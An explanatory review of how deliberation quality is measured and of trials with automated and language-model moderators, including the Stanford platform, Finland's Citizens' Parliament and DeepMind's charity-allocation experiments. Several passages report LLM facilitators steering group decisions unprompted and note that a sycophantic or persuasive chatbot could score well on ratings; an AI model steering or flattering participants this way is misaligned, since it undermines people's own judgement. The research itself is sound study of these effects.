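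This is Condorcet's paradox. Majority voting produces no stable winner, and whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. The paradox can't arise if preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it. A line from coal through gas to wind works for four of the six people, but not for the wind supporters, who like gas least.

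List and colleagues measure how close a group comes to this condition:

S = largest number of people whose rankings fit one line ÷ number of people

Here S is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means that a single line fits everyone, and cycles become less likely as S rises. If nobody ranks two options equally, the minimum for k options is 2^(k−1) ÷ k!, which is 0.67 for three options, 0.33 for four and 0.13 for five. The six people therefore have the lowest possible score. To compare questions with different numbers of options, List and colleagues calculate how far S is above its minimum as a share of the gap between the minimum and 1.

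Now suppose an expert convinces the wind supporters that gas pollutes less than coal, and they move gas up to second place. S rises to 1, and gas beats each of the other options by four votes to two, even though nobody's first choice has changed.

List and colleagues found a similar pattern on thirteen issues from nine Deliberative Polls. S rose by 0.10 on average, while agreement on the best option fell slightly. S rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention, but showed no average rise on the three most prominent ones. The rise was nearly three times as large among participants who knew more at the end as among those who knew less. This counts against the idea that people merely copied the rankings of politicians they liked, though well-informed people also have a better idea of what those politicians think.

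A rise in S suggests that participants share an understanding of the choice but doesn't establish it, because a line can fit many rankings without matching any idea that participants had in mind. Researchers pick whichever line fits the most people, separately before and after deliberation, and in eight of the thirteen cases the best-fitting line changed.

### Matching reasons with conclusions

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) tests for shared understanding more directly, by asking people about their reasons as well as their conclusions. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Deliberation Happens* that if a group reasons well together, any two people in it should agree about the policies about as much as they agree about the considerations.

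Participants say how far they agree with about 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate, such as that coal plants keep electricity cheap. They also rank a small set of policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the statements and another between their policy rankings. (They use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for opposite ones.) They then take the difference between the two correlations. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a compact formula:

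DRI = 1 − 2 × average over all pairs of |correlation on considerations − correlation on policies|

Suppose the six people's views on the considerations don't change and have the correlations shown below. The policy correlations follow from their rankings of coal, gas and wind before and after the wind supporters moved gas up to second place.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Considerations | Policies, before → after | Difference, before → after |
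|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first choice | 3 | 0.9 | 1 → 1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Coal supporter and gas supporter | 4 | −0.3 | −0.5 → −0.5 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Coal supporter and wind supporter | 4 | −0.8 | −0.5 → −1 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| Gas supporter and wind supporter | 4 | 0.4 | −0.5 → 0.5 | 0.9 → 0.1 |

The average difference falls from 0.39 to 0.15, so the DRI rises from 0.21 to 0.69. Most of the improvement comes from the gas and wind supporters, who had similar concerns all along but at first ranked the policies very differently. The coal and wind supporters now disagree completely about policy, which also improves the score because they disagree strongly about the considerations.

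A DRI of 1 means that agreement on policies matches agreement on considerations for every pair. Niemeyer and colleagues interpret a value near 0 as a lack of consistency. The lowest possible value, about −1 in groups of realistic size, would mean that people systematically drew opposite conclusions from the same considerations. In one of their examples, a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before they met, most jurors cared about the forest and the nearby reef but disagreed about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this disagreement on misleading campaign claims from both sides. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied.

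The result depends on a good list of statements. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that the lists of considerations and policies must be complete. If gas supporters care most about blackouts and the survey doesn't mention blackouts, those supporters will look inconsistent even if they are sensible.

A group can also have a high DRI because everyone in it has adopted the same reasons and conclusion. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that in their cases consistency also improved among pairs who still disagreed. Researchers studying an AI mediator would need to make the same check, since a model that persuaded everyone of one complete account of an issue would push the DRI toward 1.

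Noise is another problem, because when two people's answers are unrelated, both of their correlations will be near 0 and the formula will count the small difference between them as consistency. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated random answers and got average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. His proposed correction changes how the formula treats pairs of correlations when both are below 0.2 in size, and lowers these scores to 0.13 and −0.09. It altered the results of five real cases only slightly.

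Veri's simulation correlates answers across respondents in two halves of a group, rather than comparing individuals with each other. Its exact figures, and the increase with group size, may therefore not apply to the pairwise formula. Still, a moderately positive DRI may mean very little, and the change during deliberation is more informative than the level. As a further safeguard, Umbelino and Veri's software, *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, runs a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data to find out how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the observed one.

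### The quality of what people say

All the measures described so far use questionnaires, so they can't distinguish a thoughtful conversation from a shouting match if participants give the same answers afterward. The Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003, scores the conversation itself. Trained coders read a transcript and grade each speech. The original version, designed for parliaments, has five indicators, as Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs explain in *Discourse Quality Index*.

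| Indicator | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Others interrupt so much that the speaker can't make her point | The speaker can talk freely |
| Level of justification | No reason | Several well-developed reasons, or one problem examined in depth |
| Content of justification | The interests of one group | The common good, or help for the worst off |
| Respect | Disparages other groups, demands or counterarguments | Explicitly values them |
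| Constructive politics | Sticks to a position | Proposes a compromise on the matter under discussion |

Suppose one of the coal supporters says the plants should stay open because her brother works in one. A coder would credit her with giving a reason, but record that it appeals to a narrow interest. If she added that she understood why people near the plants worry about their lungs, and suggested closing the oldest plant first, her scores for respect and constructive politics would rise. Critics object that focusing on formal argument favors some groups' ways of speaking, so later versions of the DQI also record personal stories.

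The simplest total adds up the scores, which makes sense only if the qualities tend to occur together. In 29 parliamentary debates, Bächtiger and colleagues found that sophisticated justification had a correlation of 0.61 with appeals to the common good, but only 0.08 with respect. Speakers gave more elaborate reasons in public debates and showed more respect and compromise in closed meetings. A rude but well-argued debate could therefore get the same total as a friendly one in which nobody gave reasons. In Europolis, the EU-wide Deliberative Poll of 2009, the qualities occurred together when researchers judged each speaker over a whole discussion. About 28 percent of the 180 speakers gave a sophisticated justification and referred respectfully to other people's arguments, while 22 percent never gave a decent reason.

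No theory specifies how high a score has to be for a discussion to count as good. Bächtiger and Lindell, in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*, instead use a best-practice case for comparison. The DQI also doesn't measure whether speakers mean what they say. Bächtiger and colleagues accept that someone could score highly on every indicator with "sophisticated cheap talk" designed to manipulate the others. This is a bigger problem for AI, because developers train language models to write polite, balanced text that includes reasons.

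### Speaking time and participants' ratings

Interruptions are a poor guide to equality in a citizens' discussion, where someone may say nothing for an hour without anybody interrupting her. Later researchers count words or, as in the coding scheme in *The Foundations of Deliberative Democracy* (2012), time each speech in minutes and seconds. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, turns these times into one number:

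Gini = sum of the differences in speaking time between all pairs ÷ (number of people × total speaking time)

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people share speaking time. In a one-hour discussion among six people, it is 0 if each person speaks for 10 minutes, 0.34 if they speak for 2, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20 minutes, and 0.83 if one person speaks for the whole hour. The maximum is 1 − 1/n for n people, so researchers should be careful when comparing groups of different sizes.

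The Gini coefficient doesn't show who spoke least. A value of 0.34 is more troubling if the three quietest people all support the same party, so researchers also compare average speaking times by gender, education or party. People who get time to speak may still be ignored, and Bächtiger and colleagues describe a separate test of whether members of other groups respond to a group's arguments. An AI moderator that gives everyone equal turns could bring the Gini coefficient close to 0 without making such responses more common.

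Researchers ask participants questions such as whether they felt free to speak or thought the moderator was fair, then report the average answer or the share who agree. These ratings cover things that outside coders can't observe. A remark that a coder marks as respectful may sound condescending to the person it was aimed at, and some critics of the DQI argue that the recipient's view is the one that counts. But ratings are weak evidence about the quality of reasoning. Enríquez and colleagues warn that satisfaction can conflict with good deliberation, because people may prefer agreement and simple answers to being challenged. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore get excellent ratings.

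### Scoring transcripts with language models

Coding transcripts by hand is slow, so most studies of deliberation have relied on questionnaires. With DelibAnalysis, an early system for automating the work, researchers usually coded under 1 percent of the comments by hand and trained an algorithm on them to grade the rest. Bächtiger and colleagues report that such models generally matched the human codes at least 80 percent of the time. The models relied on features such as the length of a comment and the types of words in it, which are only loosely connected with the quality of an argument.

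Researchers can now give a language model the instructions they would give a human coder. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 6,232 statements from an online deliberation for justification and novelty, each on a scale of 1 to 5. A newer model, GPT-4o, labeled each statement as opposing the proposal, supporting it or neutral. To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers had four graduate students label 40 of the statements. All four students agreed on only 37.5 percent of them. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, on a scale where 1 means coders always agree and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. The researchers then compared the model and each student with the consensus of the other three students. The model matched the consensus at least as well as the student did in 150 of 160 comparisons.

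That figure includes ties, which are common with only three possible labels, and 40 statements is a small sample. The model's labels seem about as good as one student's, which are not very reliable. Goyal and colleagues sensibly average over many statements, so random errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors don't, and some can come from the model's instructions. GPT-4 graded justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a tight logical argument without an example could get a low score, though it would score highly on the DQI.

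Rare features are harder to score, and accuracy can be misleading for them. If 3 in 100 comments contain a personal story, software that never detects a story is still 97 percent accurate. Many of these features are also implicit. A post that calls another warm February lovely could be a joke, a complaint or a denial of climate change, depending on what came before it. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Puschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, on German posts about climate change. It then used the model with the best balance of accuracy, size and computing requirements to score 64,223 comments on X.

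They conclude that language models can reliably detect emotion and storytelling as well as reason-giving and civility, even though automated classifiers usually struggle with features that are rare or subtly expressed. The remaining errors could bias comparisons between groups of speakers. In these data, public figures were mostly civil, rational and constructive, while other users joked more, expressed more negative emotion and replied to each other more. If a model misses jokes and indirect cues, it will misjudge ordinary users more often than public figures. Spoken discussion is also difficult to classify from a transcript, which leaves out tone of voice.

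Flechtner's study gives the clearest reason not to rely on process scores alone. He had groups of five AI agents discuss twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies, and scored their conversations with AQuA, an automated version of the DQI trained on human coding. The agents averaged 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, close to the 2.98 of human participants in Europolis. But even when their instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, their DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents were courteous, gave reasons and built on each other's points, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. The human AQuA and DRI scores come from different events, so the comparison is rough.

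## Deliberative polls run by automated moderators

Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform replaces the human moderator of a Deliberative Poll with software. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), the platform's developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, report more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025.

### How the platform runs a discussion

Participants join a video call through a web browser, and the software randomly sorts those who have arrived into rooms of ideally 8 to 15 people. After some instructions and a round of introductions, a recorded voice presents the first proposal. The screen shows arguments for and against it, which the organizers have checked.

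Everyone's microphone starts muted. A participant who clicks "Request to Speak" gets 45 seconds, or joins a queue that the whole room can see. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, which stops the speaker's clock. In practice, people use this to report sound problems or ask for clarification. The developers also tried a weighted queue that was slightly more equitable, but early tests favored the simple queue because people could see how it worked.

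If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software encourages everyone to speak. It also sends a private "nudge" to anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. A human moderator in a meeting room would have to single that person out in front of the group.

Any member can ask to move on to the next proposal. The software then polls the room privately, and the group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes. The software reminds the group about this option as time runs out, and ends the discussion of a proposal at 120 percent of the planned time. In the last 15 minutes, members can each submit a question for the experts, suggest improvements to other members' questions, and rank the questions to choose two. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it.

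The platform uses both software and people to handle uncivil language. A speech recognition program transcribes the discussion, and another program scores the transcript for toxicity. If the score is high or someone uses a banned word, the software polls the other participants in the room and passes the result to a human supervisor, who can message, mute or remove the speaker. Supervisors watch many rooms at once, and a help desk deals with technical problems. The platform saves the cost of a moderator in every room, but an event still needs staff.

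AI plays a small part in the platform. It produces the transcripts and toxicity scores and tracks which arguments a group has discussed. Since May 2022, some nudges have mentioned the argument on the organizers' list that the group has discussed least. The software doesn't summarize the discussion, correct false statements or write its own arguments. Fishkin's rules already forbid human moderators to give opinions, add information or correct errors, so there was little judgment to automate. Good results from the platform are evidence that timers, a queue and group votes can do this narrow job, but they are little evidence of how well a language model would choose which point to take up or summarize a disagreement.

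### The 2021 climate poll

America in One Room: Climate and Energy took place on the platform in September 2021. NORC recruited 962 people to deliberate in 104 small groups and drew a separate control group of 661 from the same survey panel. The deliberators and the control group answered 72 policy questions in August and again in late September. The deliberators received balanced briefing materials and questioned panels of experts, as in the face-to-face poll in Dallas two years earlier.

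Participants' average answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, nearly always toward doing more about climate change. Democrats and Republicans generally moved in the same direction. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

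On 27 questions, at least 15 percent of each party started at opposite ends of the scale. The deliberators' answers to 22 of these changed significantly compared with the control group's. The Dallas poll's stricter definition of extreme polarization would have left only nine questions. The researchers preferred the longer list because it gave less noisy results, and they report that their findings also hold with the nine. When they averaged the 27 answers into one score, the control group barely moved, apart from some drift from the extremes toward the middle. Among the deliberators, those most skeptical of climate policy at the start moved furthest, which brought the parties closer together.

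In 2021 the software's nudges contained no arguments, so the push toward climate action must have come from the briefing materials, the experts, the other participants or people's own reflection.

Agreement with four factual statements about climate change also rose, as did worry about the environment. The people whose beliefs and worries changed most tended to move furthest on policy, and this link was stronger among deliberators than in the control group. This is consistent with people changing their policy views because of what they had learned. But the answers all come from the same pair of questionnaires, so people may equally have adjusted their beliefs to fit their new policy views.

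### Climate and the vote a year later

In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, the researchers asked both groups which party should control Congress and how important climate was to their vote. Taking part in the poll did not by itself strongly affect party preference. However, deliberators who considered climate important were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress than those who didn't, while in the control group the importance of climate made hardly any difference. Among people who rated climate as most important, deliberators were about 10 percent more likely than the control group to support Democratic control, and among those who rated it unimportant, deliberators were 23 percent less likely to do so.

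The researchers interpret this as a sign of "deliberative voters", who connect their considered views on policy with their vote. As a check, they repeated the analysis for crime and the state of democracy, which the groups had not discussed. Deliberators and controls differed little in how they connected those issues with party preference.

The result could have arisen without anyone changing their vote. If the event led Democrats to rate climate as more important but didn't change Republicans' ratings, the link between climate and party would become stronger. The researchers adjusted for party loyalty and initial policy views, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In a mediation analysis like the one after Dallas, changes in worry, belief and knowledge mostly helped to explain why deliberators gave climate more weight. Only changes in belief did so consistently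 for party preference.

### What a human-moderated group would have added

Every group in the climate poll had an automated moderator. Without comparison groups that had a human moderator or none, the software's effect is unknown. Comparing the results with those from Dallas can't isolate that effect, because the topic, year and setting also differed.

People also drop out of a video call more easily than an in-person event. At the in-person event in Dallas, almost everyone stayed to the end. For the climate poll, Gelauff and colleagues count 1,262 people whom the software placed in at least one room, 300 more than the researchers analyzed. A few of the extra 300 may be people who logged in under two names. But if people who disliked the format left early, the results from those who stayed would make it look better than it was.

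In a 2022 Norwegian poll on the platform, researchers had two groups discuss different topics so that each could serve as the control for the other. Both groups had agreed to deliberate online, so a difference between them can't come from the kind of person who accepts such an invitation. But this design doesn't compare the automated moderator with a human one.

### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

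Researchers in Finland made that comparison in November 2023. According to their report, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), they invited 30,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 2,333 volunteered. From these volunteers they drew a sample balanced by sex, age, education, language and region, and 671 people took part. Only 17 percent of participants were aged 65 to 80, compared with 28 percent of Finns.

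The researchers randomly assigned participants to three settings. Some met in a Helsinki hotel with human moderators, some met on Zoom with the same moderators, and the rest used the Stanford platform. Each person took part for one weekend, in a group of about ten. All participants got the same information pack and could question experts, including supporters and opponents of the proposals.

Participants discussed four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that go to the Finnish parliament if they collect 50,000 signatures. On a 0-to-10 scale, average support for a trial of supervised drug consumption rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2, and support for legalizing cannabis rose from 4.1 to 5.3. Support for moderating fuel taxes fell from 7.3 to 6.1, and support for abolishing a tax on diesel vehicles fell from 6.1 to 4.9.

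Participants also learned a lot, with their average score on eight multiple-choice questions rising from 30 to 56 percent. The share who knew that medical cannabis had been legal in Finland since 2008 rose from 31 to 85 percent. Gains were only 11 and 15 percentage points on the two questions that the information pack didn't answer, compared with an average of 29 on the other six. Participants therefore probably learned much of this by reading the pack, which would help explain why the choice of moderator made little difference to how much they learned.

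These figures combine all three settings. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund compare the settings and report that participants in each one learned, changed their opinions in the same direction and became less polarized. The amount of change differed slightly, but they conclude that the setting didn't affect outcomes overall.

This is the best evidence that automated moderation can match human moderation in a Deliberative Poll. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between participants hid a large effect. Finnish academics led the research rather than the platform's developers, although Fishkin and his Stanford colleague Alice Siu worked with them.

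It is harder to say how closely the settings matched. The Finnish report doesn't break down opinion change or learning by setting, and Gelauff and colleagues described the study in 2026 as still under review. In an earlier abstract of *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had predicted that the settings would not differ, and a small or noisy experiment tends to confirm such a prediction. Each setting had only about 20 to 24 small groups, and members of a group influence each other, so the experiment could easily have found no difference even if a modest one existed.

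### Participants were less satisfied with the software

The Finnish experiment did find a clear difference in how people felt about the event.

| | Face to face | Online, human moderator | Online, automated moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 | 234 | 237 |
| Very satisfied | 70% | 46% | 39% |
| Very or fairly satisfied | 95% | 93% | 83% |

The share of participants who were very satisfied fell mostly with the move online. The share who were at least fairly satisfied hardly changed with that move, but dropped by ten points when software replaced the moderator. On most other questions too, face-to-face participants gave the highest ratings and those with automated moderation the lowest, though ratings were high in every setting. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the setting affected how constructive and respectful the discussion was. People who met in person also reported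 a greater gain in understanding other people's perspectives.

The public announcement, *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, was more upbeat. In it, Lovio quotes Grönlund as saying that the setting did not seem to affect participants' experience significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the statistically significant difference in satisfaction that his own team reported.

A British experiment supports the idea that moving deliberation online makes it somewhat less enjoyable but changes little else. *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*, from the innovation foundation Nesta, describes 36 workshops in 2025 on AI in public services, half of them online and half in person. The organizers randomly assigned 280 people to the workshops and used the same human facilitators in both formats. Participants' attitudes moved by about 0.39 points on a scale from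 1 to 5, with no significant difference between the formats, and they rated the quality of deliberation equally highly. Only enjoyment differed, at 9.26 out of 10 in person and 8.75 online. Nesta has an interest in the result because it offers to run such workshops on its own platform.

Earlier comparisons had made the Stanford software look better. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, presented it as a self-moderating platform and found participants about as satisfied as those at in-person events on comparable topics. In the climate poll, ratings were as high as in polls with human moderators, or higher. But these comparisons were between different people at different events. The Finnish comparison was fairer because its participants came from a single pool of volunteers, and more demanding because its human moderators had attended four training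 sessions.

A ten-point drop in satisfaction may be acceptable in a one-off consultation, especially since Herne, one of the project's leaders, told Lovio that automated moderation was considerably less expensive. The drop matters more for plans to involve millions of citizens, who would need to come voluntarily and perhaps more than once.

Other benefits of deliberation could also depend on the moderator. In *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, Backström, Grönlund and colleagues use the Finnish data to compare changes in political trust, political efficacy, attitudes to democracy and the ability to see other people's perspectives. Their abstract gives no results, but they note that earlier evidence on these outcomes is more mixed than the evidence on opinions.

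In May 2025, a second randomized trial, in Nepal, compared an audio-only version of the platform with face-to-face deliberation on agricultural policy. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held. They also disclose that a fault hid the speaking nudges from participants between February 2025 and February 2026, although the logs recorded them as shown. Participants in the Nepalese trial therefore presumably never saw the nudges. If the results were similar anyway, the nudges may matter less than the queue and the agenda.

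### Opinion mixing in Meta's Community Forums

Meta worked with Stanford on two very large polls that used the platform. The 2022 poll, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality, covered 32 countries and 19 languages. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, covered four countries. Goyal and colleagues used both polls to measure opinion mixing, comparing deliberators with randomly assigned control groups who only answered the two questionnaires.

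| | 2022 deliberators | 2022 control group | 2023 deliberators | 2023 control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median Kendall's tau | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Pairs of people who changed order | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance grew | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

The effect was very consistent but small. Deliberators mixed more than the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. Based on the median values of tau, over thirty of every hundred pairs of people changed order without deliberation, and about three more did with it.

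The variance results are better evidence of whether opinions homogenized. People in the control groups became slightly more alike on nearly every question, just from answering twice. Among participants who deliberated, opinions became more varied on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022, but in 2023 they usually converged, and by more than in the control group. Automated moderation therefore does not consistently make a population's opinions more alike. Neither forum had human moderators, so it is unknown whether they would have affected variance differently.

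These calculations leave out people who answered "no opinion" in either questionnaire. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among deliberators, and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent in the control group. Some people were forming an opinion for the first time, which neither tau nor the variance captures.

### What the groups said and how they changed

Goyal and colleagues studied social influence using data from *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event on the platform with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. The event had no control group, but they could match what people said in each of 116 small groups with how the group's opinions changed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated statements from the event as 0 for opposition to a proposal, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support.

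Groups that spoke more favorably about a proposal moved further toward it. A group whose statements averaged 1.5 ended up about 0.8 points more favorable on a 0-to-10 scale than an otherwise similar group whose statements averaged 1. The link was weaker but still clear among people who had said nothing about the proposal. They may have changed their minds by listening, but the briefing materials could also have persuaded the whole group beforehand, so that those who spoke were expressing a change the silent members shared.

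The link was stronger in groups that justified their statements better, while the novelty of what people said made no detectable difference. Goyal and colleagues take this as evidence that people respond to good reasons. But GPT-4 gave higher justification scores to statements with anecdotes, so the finding may partly reflect how persuasive stories are.

On average, 28 percent of a group's members said nothing about a given proposal, even though the software made it easy to join the speaking queue and prompted those who stayed quiet. Some may have had nothing to add, and others may have spoken on another proposal.

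### An experiment with AI that contributes content

In spring 2026, researchers from the University of Turku planned to test AI in roles that the Stanford software leaves to people. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 400 Finnish university students discuss the use of AI in higher education. The experiment independently varies whether participants use AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helps integrate their viewpoints. The four resulting combinations, including one with no AI in either role, allow the researchers to estimate the effect of each use separately and check whether the two together have a larger effect than either alone. They measure knowledge, attitudes, trust and the perceived quality of the discussion and its outcome. The abstract does not report results.

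## Experiments with language models facilitating live groups

Stanford's software applies the same rules in every room. A language model acting as facilitator determines when to step in and what to write, so it can help the group, and influence the result, in more ways than a timer and a queue can. Researchers have tested such facilitators mostly in text chats of 5 to 15 minutes among three to five people, a much smaller undertaking than a weekend of deliberation.

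### Dividing money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that researchers at Google DeepMind ran in November 2025. The 879 participants (846 different people, because a few took part twice) divided donations among charities in groups of three. In each of three rounds, the members of a group saw three of nine charities, privately divided a budget among them, discussed the choice by text for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the final allocations, and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed. Participants therefore had a reason to seek consensus, which the organizers of Deliberative Polls try to avoid.

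The first experiment, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each model got the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second experiment, with 675 participants, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with no facilitation. The "summarization" facilitator recapped people's views and suggested how to proceed. The "principles" facilitator looked for six common problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and had a recommended response to each. The instructions for both strategies told the model not to introduce new ideas. Every group went through all three conditions of its experiment in random order.

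To measure consensus, Parisi and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, the same statistic that researchers use for agreement between coders:

alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between members' shares for the same charity ÷ average squared difference between all the shares in the group)

consensus score = (300 × alpha + 100) ÷ 4, with a minimum of 0

Suppose the three members choose splits of 60/20/20, 40/40/20 and 50/30/20. The two averages are 133 and 450, so alpha is 0.70 and the consensus score is 78. Identical splits score 100. Because the formula divides by how unevenly the group spreads its money, it can give odd results when a group favors an equal split. A group whose members chose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 would score 0, even though they differ by at most one point on any charity. The researchers also calculated simpler measures, such as the change in the standard deviation,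 with similar results.

Discussion raised the consensus score by an average of 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 points with the summarization facilitator and 7.1 points with the principles facilitator. The differences between these three conditions were not statistically significant. There was little room for improvement, since the median score after discussion was already 100. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups that start out deeply divided. Every group in the first experiment had a facilitator, so that experiment can't show whether facilitation helped.

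### Why people liked the facilitator

Participants nonetheless tended to prefer the rounds with a facilitator. Those who cared most about how the money was allocated were the least likely to prefer going without one. Many gave as a reason that the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, a theme that came up 90 times for the summarization facilitator and 106 times for the principles one.

Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participation did not become more equal. They measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages that the three members sent. This variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with summarization and 2.14 with principles. Groups with either facilitator sent about 14 messages per discussion instead of 15.

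It isn't clear that people felt more included at the time. After each round, they rated from 1 to 5 whether they had felt heard and understood. The average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either strategy. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions. Some participants may have liked the facilitator for other reasons and mentioned inclusion only when they had to explain their preference.

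The facilitators also wrote a lot. In the first experiment, Gemini averaged 539 words per five-minute discussion, while the three participants together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini wrote even more than Gemini. Participants preferred both to Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. Developers who choose a facilitator by its popularity might therefore get one that leaves people little time to talk to each other.

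### How facilitation changed where the money went

The facilitators changed some of the groups' decisions without changing how much the members agreed. Compared with participants without a facilitator, those with the principles facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget, and those with the summarization facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33 percent that each charity would get in an equal split. In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than the unfacilitated groups in the second experiment did.

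After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating members' proposals, which made unusual ones seem more prominent and legitimate. Nobody had instructed the models to favor any charity. In one discussion, a participant wanted to give 40 percent to each of two animal charities and 20 percent to one that houses orphans. Another preferred 50 percent for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but said he could easily change. Gemini restated both splits, described a strong preference for animals, and asked whether there was any reason to give the orphans a share. Seconds later, the first participant offered to raise each animal charity to 50 percent. She might have done so anyway, but the summary made the more extreme proposal look like the group's direction.

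This exploratory analysis allowed 18 comparisons, across nine charities and two strategies, so one could easily look significant by chance at the usual threshold. Both shifts for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, well under that threshold. However, if the test treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the certainty, because their discussion had just made their answers more similar. The evidence that facilitation affected some allocations is fairly good, but the explanation for the effect has less support. Researchers could test it by randomly varying whether the facilitator repeats people's numbers.

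No group had a human facilitator, so it is unknown whether this kind of steering is worse with AI. A person writing proposals on a flipchart might have the same effect. Parisi and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would hire a facilitator for a five-minute chat. That is a fair defense of the comparison for office meetings, but organizers of mini-publics normally have human moderators and need to know what would change if AI replaced them.

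### Bringing out what only some members know

A good discussion lets a group use knowledge that its members hold separately. Someone who has lived on disability benefits, for example, may know something about a proposed reform that nobody else in the group knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member gets some of the facts and the group can find the best option only by combining them. Groups often fail because they keep discussing the facts everyone has.

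In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers randomly assigned groups to have no facilitator, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human facilitators were participants without special training. They and GPT-4o received the same core instructions and no information about the cities.

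Groups with GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. In 61 percent of the GPT-4o groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 47 percent of the human-facilitated groups and 39 percent of those without a facilitator. A likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25 percent of theirs. Some participants found this helpful, while others felt pressured. On average, they rated GPT-4o as better than the human facilitators at drawing out information, but also as more distracting.

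The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The best city was chosen by 23 percent of the GPT-4o groups, 30 percent of human-facilitated groups, and 31 percent of groups without a facilitator, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Every member's initial facts had favored the same inferior city, and the groups' choices depended more on what they said about that city than about the best one.

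*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a better result. In it, 414 people in groups of three chose among three candidates for a university job. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all members saw the same four ratings, and each member also saw two that the others couldn't. One copy of GPT-5 scored how useful three kinds of message would be at a given moment: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a challenge to an emerging consensus. If any score was above 70 out of 100, the model wrote that message. It did not have the candidates' ratings. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others it wrote to each member privately.

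All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of the groups without facilitation and in 56.5 percent of the groups with either version of the AI. Six of the ratings for the right candidate were known to only some members. Groups without AI brought up 1.7 of these on average, groups in which the AI messaged members privately brought up 1.9, and groups in which it addressed everyone brought up 2.3. Only the last figure was significantly higher than without AI, by about 0.6 ratings per group.

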